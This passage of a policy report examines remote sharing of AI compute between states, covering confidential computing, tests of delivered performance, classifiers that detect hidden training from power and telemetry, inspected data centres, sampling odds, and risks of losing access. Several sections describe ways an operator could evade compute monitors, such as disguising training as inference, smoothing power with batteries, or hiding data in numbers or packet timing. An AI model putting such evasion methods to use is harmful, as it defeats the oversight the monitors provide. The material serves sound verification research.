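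The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary business customer, who mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees and can assume that the cloud company guards its own building. It fails for a state that fears its host, because the host's intelligence service can physically enter the data centre, perhaps with the provider's help and perhaps under a court order that forbids the provider to mention it. Nvidia's promise has the same limit. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system should resist "basic" physical attacks, but they exclude sophisticated ones, which a government can carry out.

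Some attacks require no physical access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware describes one from 2026, called Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, with a success rate of 100%. Chip makers can often fix this kind of flaw, but the customer has to check that the host installed the fix. Hosts may also learn something from a protected machine's pattern of memory use, even if they cannot read the contents. AMD's *TDXRay* treats this as known behaviour that AMD does not promise to prevent, and advises programmers to write software that reveals less through its memory use.

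Confidential computing is still worth having. It prevents casual snooping, stops a provider from simply complying with a routine demand for readable data, and forces a hostile host to mount a deliberate operation that it might have to explain if discovered. That is probably enough protection for most health ministries, but relying on it for military secrets would be reckless.

An intermediary can partly reduce this risk, since its guards and cameras make it much harder to reach the machines unnoticed. Intel advises users to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and says that owners can show during attestation which machines they control. The ministry could then release its key only to servers in its own government's hall. However, this creates the same risk for the sending state. The intermediary's engineers now have physical access to the hardware, so the sending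 state cannot take attestation reports from that hall at face value.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealed enclosures around AI chips that would erase the chips' secrets if anyone, even a state, tampered with them. The enclosures would help both sides, but a receiving state that needs compute now cannot wait for them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

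### Testing what the host delivers

The ministry can measure speed without the host's help by timing a standard job and comparing the result with a known figure. For example, Asad and Grunseid's eight B200s produced about 2,450 tokens per second in confidential mode while running a large open-weight model that answered 32 requests at once. If the ministry rents the same server, runs the same test and gets 2,000 tokens per second, it has good reason to complain.

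The state using the chips remotely should time the test with a clock at home, because confidential mode restricts the AI chip's precise timers to prevent leaks, and some of them can return negative durations. A network delay of a tenth of a second does not matter in a test that lasts ten minutes.

Single measurements in the benchmark varied by about two percentage points, so one test will reveal a 10% shortfall but not a 1% one. If the errors are independent, the average of n tests has an error of about:

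2 ÷ √n percentage points

Sixteen tests bring it down to half a percentage point, which is enough to detect a lasting shortfall of 1%. A host could still evade detection by running at full speed only when it recognised a test. The ministry can address this during training, because each step of a run normally processes the same amount of text. If its program sends back a short signal after every hundred steps, the ministry can measure speed throughout the run.

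Slow results often have innocent causes. Asad and Grunseid once measured a loss of 16% on a job whose true loss was 2%, only because nobody had restarted the machine. The contract should therefore specify the software, the settings and a baseline that both sides measure together on the first day. Attestation also helps, because each chip has its own key and the ministry can ask all 64 to sign a fresh random number at the same moment. The host then could not pass off an older chip model as a newer one unless it could forge the reports.

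To check that nobody altered the work, the ministry can repeat part of it on a machine it trusts. Suppose it divides the training run into 1,000 segments, saves the model after each one and repeats k of them at random. If the host tampered with a share f of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the host altered 5% of the segments, 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. Those checks take 174 chip-hours, or less than four days on two chips at home. If the host altered only one of the thousand segments, the same checks would catch it 6% of the time. The comparison also needs some tolerance, because chips may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. A patient attacker could hide a small change within that tolerance.

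When a finished model answers questions abroad, the ministry can keep a copy at home and check a sample of the answers against it. Harack and colleagues suggest that a host could also supply several parallel streams of evidence from its hardware, to show that its agents have altered nothing and that no data leaves without permission. The ministry can't test for itself whether data has left. Copying slows nothing down and changes no answers, so a host that copied everything would pass every test above. Only the hardware's protections and the host's restraint prevent such copying.

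Encryption cannot stop the host from shutting the machines down. Gu and colleagues note that the security design does not cover availability, because whoever controls the host can always deny service. Nertney and Mandakolathur also admit that software cannot stop a host from cutting a customer's power or network connection. The patient records would stay secret after such a cut, because the chip loses its temporary keys when it resets. However, the ministry would lose any unsaved work and could not turn the chips back on.

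## How can the sending state check what the compute is used for?

A sending state needs some evidence that a job breaks the rules before it shuts the job down. A cloud provider already has part of that evidence, because it bills for chip-hours and can see how much electricity a customer's chips draw and how much data passes between them and out of the building.

Training and inference look different in these measurements. Inference only runs data forward through a model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's numbers, and then an update that makes the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the data forward. During the update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, so its power draw dips briefly. When many chips train one model together, they also pause about once a second to exchange results, which makes the whole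 facility's power draw rise and fall.

### Telling training from inference

Nvidia's chips constantly report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of chip. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases, and it distinguished AI training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

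The researchers also spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and then improving the classifier to detect them. The disguises included mixing training with inference, slowing the chips down and imitating cryptocurrency mining. On average, the classifier recognised 95% of disguised runs when the type of disguise was new to it. It did worst, at 43 to 87%, when the evader had studied an earlier version of it. Disguises that spread the training over several chips failed at least 99.6% of the time, which is encouraging because any large training run needs many chips.

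The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute windows in which no training took place. A chip that runs only inference produces 2,880 such windows a day, so the classifier would flag about 88 of them as training. A provider could set a higher threshold or wait for several alarms in a row before contacting a customer.

These results depend on honest readings. The customer of an ordinary virtual machine can't tamper with the provider's software, but a customer who rents bare metal could replay old readings, and so could an intermediary's engineers, who control the software that collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, the H100's successor. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other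 workloads. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested each of their four disguises against a classifier trained on the others. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which combined decoy inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes few of the model's numbers, was caught only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during the update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

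A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of forbidden work, and a cheater may do something the examples don't cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors record a chip's power draw during approved work and investigate whenever it later looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one H200 with a small model. The system learned only from recordings of inference and idling. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

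However, the method can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the first recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, and the system then completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still flagged openly run training, so a test with that kind of training would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips run during the recording.

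A meter on a large data centre's main power supply would be much simpler than probes on individual chips, which would be expensive to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed only two readings a second.

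Only one of the eight hiding methods tested in the study worked well. It varied the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm in power use disappeared. Its most effective form hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of these runs. In a small real training experiment, the method required 93% more compute to reach the same result. The study's weakness is that its power data came from a model of a data centre. A real operator could also smooth out the rhythm by putting a large battery between the chips and the meter, and some innocent workloads have a rhythm similar to that of training.

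All of these experiments test whether someone is training a model, but a state that shares compute will usually allow training. The health ministry, for example, wants the compute to train a model. The sending state could use the classifiers to enforce an agreement that permits only inference, or to confirm a customer's claim to be running inference. The classifiers can't distinguish a model that summarises patient records from a model of the same size that a defence ministry wants. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look alike, and that models can increasingly gain ability from extra computation while they answer.

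### Limiting the amount of computation

A sending state may care more about how much a customer computes than about what kind of work it does. If the customer declares a job, the electricity bill should in principle show whether the chips did anything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work could escape notice this way. The energy that a chip needs for each operation varies with the length of the numbers, their values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can do the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the saved energy on something else:

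hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × gap between the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, it could in theory reach at most 116% of everything the machine could have computed in the declared number format, exceeding 100% because the hidden work may use shorter numbers. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%. With every extra restriction that Kimpson and colleagues considered, including the right to re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%.

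An electricity meter is therefore a weak check on an intermediary's register of users. If the 5.9% limit also held for 1,000 H100-class chips, an intermediary could hide about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a 30-day month. That is enough to do the health ministry's training run 36 times, so the sending state could rule out secret training of a frontier model but could not rule out secret fine-tuning.

Restricting the network is cruder but may work better. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Text questions and answers need little bandwidth, so inference could continue as normal, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train one large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and monitor them with cameras, without anyone having to read the customer's code.

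These limits suit shared compute well because they permit small training runs and block large ones. A group of 128 H100-class chips running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, roughly a sixth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The health ministry's run would take less than a day on one group. However, the limits would hamper work with images and video, and they would become much less effective if training across separate data centres becomes as efficient as Harack and colleagues assume.

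### A data centre that both sides have inspected

To check rules about what a job computes, the sending state needs evidence about the computation itself. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would provide this evidence without revealing the user's secrets. They designed it for a prover (the state showing that it follows the rules) whose data centre is on its own territory. Under a receiver-controlled intermediary, the receiving state is the prover but the data centre is in the sending state, which should make inspection easier to arrange.

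Under the scheme, inspectors from both states first check the building against its plans, and the chips and cables against an agreed list. Seals and cameras then guard against changes, and the inspectors return when someone replaces equipment, when one side demands a visit, and at random times. Sensors can monitor for tampering without revealing what the chips compute. AI chips often break down, so an inspector may have to attend many repairs.

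Nobody knows how to examine every part of an advanced AI chip without destroying it, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Taking a few chips apart proves little about the rest, since there is no known way to show that two chips are identical. The scheme therefore depends on surrounding the AI chips with simpler devices that both sides can examine or build together.

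Around the inspected hardware the states set up a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. Harack and colleagues give four versions:

- An air gap, with no connection to the outside at all. People carry encrypted files in and out, which would defeat most of the purpose of remote access.
- Devices that record all traffic at the edge of the facility, and perhaps also around each group of chips inside it.
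- Gateways that encrypt everything leaving with one key from each state, like the equipment that could hold back the health ministry's finished model.
- A combination of recording and encryption.

A perimeter shows that data has passed but not what the data means. For example, a user could hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise.

The machines inside the perimeter then produce cryptographic commitments, which serve as fingerprints of the work. These can come from confidential computing, which attests to the code, inputs and outputs, or from network devices that fingerprint the data passing between groups of chips. Using both would make cheating harder. The sending state receives the fingerprints as the work proceeds, and the receiving state keeps the full records.

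Checks take place in a second data centre on neutral ground, which both states have also inspected. This site only checks records, and the shared compute stays in the sending state. The receiving state submits the records for the parts of the work being examined. The site confirms that these records match the fingerprints and then runs the sending state's tests on them. Confidential computing hides the records from the sending state and the test questions from the receiving state. Both states learn the result, and the site deletes the data.

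To use the neutral site, the health ministry would have to send samples of its patient records to a third country, which its own law may forbid. A small set of trusted machines in the same building as the training could avoid the transfer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider both on-site and off-site versions of this setup. They suggest that the receiving state could limit leaks by making sure the tests report very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

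Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that does all this, though they believe current hardware could come close. The commitments also have to cover everything, because a perfect record of 990 chips is of little use if another ten are unrecorded.

### The odds of catching a forbidden job

The neutral site only needs to check a sample of the records. Suppose an intermediary runs 1,000 chips and its log divides their work into segments of ten chip-hours, or 72,000 segments in a 30-day month. If the site picks 1% of them at random and repeats the computation, it needs 7,200 chip-hours, equivalent to ten chips running all month. Checking the facility would therefore add about 1% to its computing bill, excluding the cost of building a secure site.

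If the site checks each segment with probability p, the chance that it examines at least one segment of a forbidden job that spans m segments is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If p is 1%, the chance of catching a job of 500 segments is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The chance of catching a job of 50 segments is only about 39%. A secret run as large as the health ministry's would fill 290 segments, and the site would catch it about 95% of the time.

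| Share of segments checked | Job of 5 segments | Job of 50 segments | Job of 500 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Sampling therefore works well for rules about large training runs, which can't be short, but badly for harmful inference. Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon may need only a few minutes of computing, so sampling at any practical rate would almost certainly miss the request.

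The percentages depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the log contains every segment. If a forbidden job ran on unrecorded chips, or on recorded chips during hours that the log lists as idle, sampling cannot find it. The scheme therefore needs the inspections and the perimeter, and the sending state has to compare the log with the number of chip-hours available.

The other major assumption is that a check always detects a violation in the segment it examines. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the 500-segment job drops to 92% and the 50-segment job to 22%. These figures assume that each check fails independently. If the test can't detect a certain kind of job, it will miss every segment of that job, and more sampling won't help.

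The choice of segments must also stay secret until the receiving state has committed to its records. Finally, the records must be genuine. Rerunning a segment shows that the stated inputs produce the stated results, but Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might be able to fake results it never computed. An intermediary could use such fakes to account for chip-hours it spent on something else. Researchers have proposed further tests to guard against this.

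### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One layer uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps that copy data passing between chips and the other with sensors that measure things such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work.

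The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, since states have used them for decades. Their effect is hard to predict, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They would probably work better on a cloud company with thousands of employees than on an intermediary with a few dozen officials, who would be informing on their own government.

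Features inside the chips could give the most precise evidence, but they include confidential computing and share its weaknesses. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices largely avoid these problems because they can be simple and existing data centres can add them. However, the most thorough network taps would need changes to the equipment around the chips, and the sensors leave a margin of error.

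Petrie and colleagues propose building the rules into the hardware. Their design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside the tamper-proof enclosure, where it can inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip. It could report how much computation went into a model, or stop the computation at an agreed limit. The states could change the rules through software updates that both must sign. Updates might be due every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working.

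| Method | Maturity | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence (Baker and colleagues) | Long in use, with uncertain effect | Little preparation |
| Inspectors read the user's code (Scher and Thiergart) | No new technology | None, if the user agrees |
| Slow connections between groups of chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Existing equipment with minor changes | Short |
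| Power sensors and network taps (Baker and colleagues) | Sensors tested on single chips; taps mostly at the design stage | Depends on further research |
| Inspected data centres and a neutral site (Harack and colleagues) | The parts exist, the whole does not | A few years of serious effort |
| Secure processor beside existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Early design | Under two years for one version |
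| Rules built into new chips (Scher and Thiergart; Petrie and colleagues) | Early design | Three to five years, or "several" |

These lead times should be read as estimates of how many years of funded work the designs need, not of when they will be ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated under two years, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described this family of designs as early-stage.

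Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a network tap that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. Passive splitters in the optical cables would give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither would have to trust the other's processor. The design also removes ways to hide messages, such as in the exact timing of data packets. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is far less than the chips cost, so a state that is serious about sharing compute could pay for it.

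A sending state could check its customers' computations with techniques designed for customers who distrust their provider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records training and inference as a series of fingerprinted blocks. A checker can repeat any block in protected hardware and compare the results, allowing for rounding differences. Since the blocks don't depend on each other, many machines can check them at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a test of whether a provider used the model it claimed to use. The test follows random paths through the model's network, so the checker examines only a fraction of it.

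Checking most receiving states would not require the most elaborate methods. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months, while the health ministry wants 64 chips for two weeks. An intermediary with thousands of chips would be within their scope, even if each user's share is small.

### What each arrangement allows

With a cloud service, monitoring can begin immediately because the provider already runs the machines and can log which programs a customer starts. The sending state can require a domestic provider by law to keep these logs. Confidential computing would hide the customer's data and code from the provider, but not the facility's electricity use or the amount of network traffic. On managed platforms, the provider may also supply the training program, in which case it knows a great deal about the job in advance.

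When an intermediary is involved, the sending state needs its consent for almost every check. By measuring electricity use and network traffic outside the hall, the sending state could probably tell that someone is training a large model. It would need access to the hall to learn anything more specific, and the receiving state may have chosen an intermediary precisely to prevent that access.

Some of the intermediary's objections would be justified. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken from a chip 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing, even when confidential computing protects that data. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second. A probe used to detect hidden training could therefore also be used for spying. Power readings taken from a whole facility twice a second carry much less risk. If the sending state wants finer measurements, the neutral site could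 analyse them so that the host never sees the raw data.

The sending state has the most leverage before the lease begins. It can make the agreed list of chips, the slow connections between groups of chips and the network taps conditions of entry, and install the equipment while the hall is still empty. Adding these measures later would interrupt work and look like an accusation. The same seals and cameras would also benefit the receiving state by helping it notice if the host tampered with the machines it leases.

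### Uses that look alike

Even a complete and accurate record may not show whether a use is harmful. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches software for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Similarly, the health ministry might train a model to transcribe doctors' conversations in a local language, and the interior ministry could use it to transcribe tapped phone calls.

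States can write rules about things that a machine can measure, such as the size of a training run, the data used in it or the model's score on a test, but these are only proxies for what the states care about. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about the amount of computation may not prevent a dangerous capability, and they treat the choice of good rules as a separate problem. A sending state that worries about surveillance would learn more from asking who will receive the finished model than from examining how the user trained it. But checks on the compute cannot show how the model is used after it leaves the data center.

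The log is incomplete if a model in the data centre can use outside tools, such as searching the web, running programs on other computers or sending messages. It shows the model's request and the reply, but not what the other computer did in between, which might have included the forbidden part of the job. Requests to ordinary websites could also secretly carry data out, and replies could bring in instructions that no inspector has approved.

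Repeating the work also becomes harder, since a web page may have changed by the time the neutral site loads it. The log could store each reply for the site to use, but it would still omit whatever happened elsewhere. Harack and colleagues say that their scheme is not enough on its own for models that use outside tools, and that the problems may be impossible to resolve.

A sending state could deal with this by allowing connections only to a short list of tools whose operators also keep records. This would hardly affect the ministry's training run, which needs no web access, but it would seriously restrict a public service that has to look up current drug prices or book appointments. For such services, the sending state may have to accept that it can check only the part of the work done on its own territory.

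## Can the receiving state count on continued access?

A receiving state can accept every check and obey every rule and still lose access, because the machines are in another country. Harack and colleagues treat the credibility of continued access as a matter of political signalling and commitment, and leave it outside their study. A government that wants to run a public service on foreign machines has to judge how credible the promise of access is.

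### How a host can end access

The host state controls the data centre's grid power and network cables, no matter who operates the machines. If it cuts the electricity, batteries typically keep a data centre running for some minutes and diesel generators for a day or two, after which more fuel has to come in on the host's roads. If it orders telecoms companies to disconnect the site, the chips keep running but nobody abroad can use them through the cables. A satellite dish could carry short questions and answers, but the host also decides who may operate a transmitter. As a last resort, the host can send police or soldiers to take the building. Harack and colleagues argue that every scheme has to account for seizure by force, however unlikely, and that the host may end up with the hardware when a party leaves an agreement.

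To cut off access to a cloud service, the host state only has to order the provider to close an account. This takes minutes, and outsiders may never hear about it.

A receiver-controlled intermediary can't prevent a shutdown, but it is likely to get some warning. The host has no administrator account, so it has to interfere with the power, the cables or the door, and the engineers inside will notice. If the power fails first, even ten minutes of battery helps. The health ministry's finished model, at 14 gigabytes, would take about two minutes to send home over a one-gigabit line. (If everything leaving the site needs a key from each state, the copy is useless without the host's, so the sending state's safeguard removes one of the receiving state's.)

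The intermediary also keeps custody of its data, because its staff hold the keys and the disks and can destroy both. For a neutral data centre, Harack and colleagues suggest that each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory, without the other's consent. An intermediary could negotiate for the same right, so that a host that seized the hall by force would get the chips but not the patient records.

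Interference would also do more damage to the host's diplomatic relations. Closing a cloud account looks like a company's decision to comply with the law, whereas raiding another government's institution is an open dispute between states. The extra damage is limited, though. In August 2017 the United States gave Russia two days to close its consulate in San Francisco, even though consulates have stronger protection in international law than a data centre is likely to get.

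### Two Microsoft customers in 2025

Two disputes over Microsoft's services show that a customer can lose a cloud account for political reasons. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that a sanctioned official had been disconnected, but said that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped serving the court itself. Microsoft's statement does not seem to have reassured the court. In October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

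The other customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later its staff lost their Microsoft email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, saying Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, even though its licences were fully paid and neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored the services within about a week and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running.

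A provider can close a compute account in the same way as an email account, and a thousand AI chips are much harder to replace than email. Nayara's case may be the more worrying for a receiving state, since the sanctions came from neither the customer's government nor the provider's. A ministry that rents from a multinational company is exposed to every government whose penalties that company fears. Nayara did have a local court with some hold over Microsoft's business in a large market, an advantage many ministries lack.

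Microsoft had already promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this promise into contracts with European governments. It also planned to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Such a promise could give a customer more time. It would probably not have helped Khan, because sanctions against one person do not suspend the whole service.

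### Coercion, and the case for conditions

A host can benefit from its power to cut off access without using it. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading AI state could use sharing to coerce poorer countries. It could restrict a technology that trade would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for a deal that mainly preserves its own lead. Or it could share on good terms at first, wait until the recipient's economy and public services depend on the arrangement, and then threaten to end it unless the recipient adopts certain policies. Remote compute is well suited to the second method because the host can cut off access easily and with immediate effect.

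Even well-meant safety conditions can entrench an unequal relationship. Dennis and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for the sake of general security. The restrictions also locked in an inequality that those states increasingly resent.

Dennis and colleagues also make the counterargument that conditional access can give states a reason to follow safety rules. The power to withdraw access also makes some governments willing to share. A sending state that could never stop a forbidden training run would probably offer much less compute, or none.

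This reply is convincing for conditions on the compute itself, such as a ban on resale or a limit on the size of training runs, but it doesn't justify threatening to cut off access over a vote at the United Nations or a mining concession. An agreement can separate the two kinds of condition by listing the grounds for cutting off access in advance and letting the receiving state show that none of them applies. An honest user could then use the same logs and fingerprints that let a host detect cheating to help defend itself. The host could still suspend a single suspicious job at once, but would need an arbitrator's approval for anything wider.

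### American chips for the Emirates

The clearest recent test of how far a state can rely on American AI supply involves chip exports to the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the two countries agreed to cooperate on AI and announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in the Emirates. The US government later approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to the Emirati company G42. A year after the announcement, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that the government had approved only a fraction of the promised chips and that none had arrived, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026).

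The terms then improved sharply on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into a group of close export-control partners and gave its government agencies, G42 and Core42 access to advanced chips without a licence. American companies with operations there, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, got the same access (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The official reasons include the country's export controls, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its help in the war against Iran (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

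G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Department of Commerce gives notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they have to apply to keep it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that the clause baffled export-control experts, who said they had never seen anything like it. Becoming a U.S. company could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake, or perhaps creating a separate board for the most sensitive parts of the business.

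G42 says that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all requirements. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security and disputed some of the commentary on it. American critics complain that Washington was too generous. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

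The deadline may simply give Washington a way out if, for example, the technology leaks to China. EnterpriseAM reports two less comfortable explanations: the administration may want something to bargain with, or it may want a stake in G42. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the companies.

The November 2026 rule on remote access changed the terms again, though perhaps less than it first appears. The July rule had already kept a licence requirement on chips bound for the Emirates for everyone not on its approved list. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement behind this and replaced it with one specific to the Emirates, which Holland & Knight describe as a new licence requirement with an exception for approved entities. The new limit on remote access by Chinese and other restricted companies also applies to Emirati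 data centres.

The Emirates has more leverage than almost any other receiving state. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yet the country's champion companies could count on access for only nine months. Permission for its ministries has no end date but does not cover government-owned companies or contractors.

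If G42 became American, it would secure its supply of chips but reduce its customers' independence. Its "sovereign AI" service promises foreign governments that they keep legal and political control over their work, yet G42 would then be subject to the CLOUD Act. Andrew Leber, a critic of the July rule, told EnterpriseAM that this would fatally undermine the pitch.

The case also shows an advantage of physical transfer. The licence rules govern deliveries and transfers, so if the approval lapsed, G42 would struggle to get new chips but could presumably keep running those it has. Its position would weaken over years as the chips aged, whereas a remote user can lose all access within hours.

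### When the data centre is at home

A state's enemies can attack chips on its soil. EnterpriseAM reports that strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the Emirates in March 2026, soon after the war began, and damaged two of the company's zones there. (A zone is one or more data centres that a cloud company runs separately from its others, so that a failure in one zone does not spread.) In September Amazon said it could not restore data and resources that existed only in one of those zones.

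Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it helped supply intelligence to the American military. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that Iran would be unlikely to bomb the Emirates' data centres if they were serving China. Both sides had a case to make, but if either account is right, a data centre's foreign connections can make it a target. A country that attracts an American cloud company to gain some independence may therefore also risk attack by that company's enemies.

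Builders in the region now spend $5 million to $20 million per site on fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, none of which can stop a missile. They are still building, and the Middle East has 2.2 gigawatts of capacity under construction on top of roughly one gigawatt in operation. Jesse Marks, a consultant, points out that a global cloud company can move work from a damaged site to another country. A state that runs its own data centre may have nowhere else to run that work.

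A data centre in a distant, peaceful state protects access to computing power for a country at risk of invasion or bombardment. Most poor countries face no such threat, and for them the host's politics are probably the larger risk.

### What nuclear fuel guarantees delivered

Countries with nuclear power have faced a similar problem for half a century. Most reactors need enriched uranium, few countries can make it, and enrichment equipment can also produce material for bombs. Suppliers have therefore tried to persuade other states that they can rely on imports.

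Iranian officials cite their country's experience with Eurodif when they explain why they want their own uranium enrichment. Eurodif was a French-led company that built an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion for the plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake, which entitled it to 10% of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying. It later asked for its uranium, and France refused. Iran regards this as a broken promise, while France held that Iran had abandoned its obligations and that the contract had expired. Under a 1991 settlement, Iran got back about $1.6 billion, including interest, and remained a shareholder, but it never received the uranium.

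Russia set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia each bought a 10% share, which gave them access to enrichment but not to the technology. Russia also keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can direct to a country that has lost its supply for political reasons. The IAEA owns a separate bank in Kazakhstan, which has operated since 2019 and cost donors about $150 million. It holds 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor from empty.

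| Arrangement | What it guaranteed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's stake in Eurodif | 10% of the plant's output | No; Iran got money back but no uranium |
| Angarsk centre | Access to enrichment for shareholders | For a time; Ukraine turned away from Russian fuel after the invasion of 2022 |
| Angarsk reserve | Uranium on the IAEA's instruction after a political cut-off | No known use |
| IAEA fuel bank | Uranium as a last resort, for states that meet safeguards rules | No known use |

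Ownership did not secure delivery in the Eurodif case, because the plant was in France. A receiving state that buys chips and keeps them in a data center abroad would be in much the same position. The two uranium reserves are better designed, because an international body decides who qualifies and a political disagreement with a supplier does not disqualify a state. But nobody has tested them in a crisis. The uranium at Angarsk still has to leave Russia, and because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA had to arrange transit through Russia and China for the reserve there.

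Nuclear fuel differs from compute mainly in how long a supply lasts. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, so a government whose supplier stops deliveries has months to find another. Compute can't be stored, and a service that depends on it stops when the connection is cut. Stored uranium also keeps its value, whereas AI chips become outdated quickly. At the current pace of growth, the ratio of a fixed chip reserve to new sales will fall to a sixteenth of its starting value after three years.

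A compute reserve would be easier to run than a fuel bank in one respect, because its chips need not lie idle. They could run non-urgent work, such as academic simulations, and switch within hours to jobs from a country that has lost access. Renting a thousand chips at $3 per chip-hour costs about $26 million a year, so the $150 million that funded the IAEA's fuel bank would cover nearly six years. Deciding which countries qualify would be harder. The IAEA already inspects nuclear material and can say whether a country is in good standing, but no organisation has a comparable role for AI.

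### Treaties and prepayment

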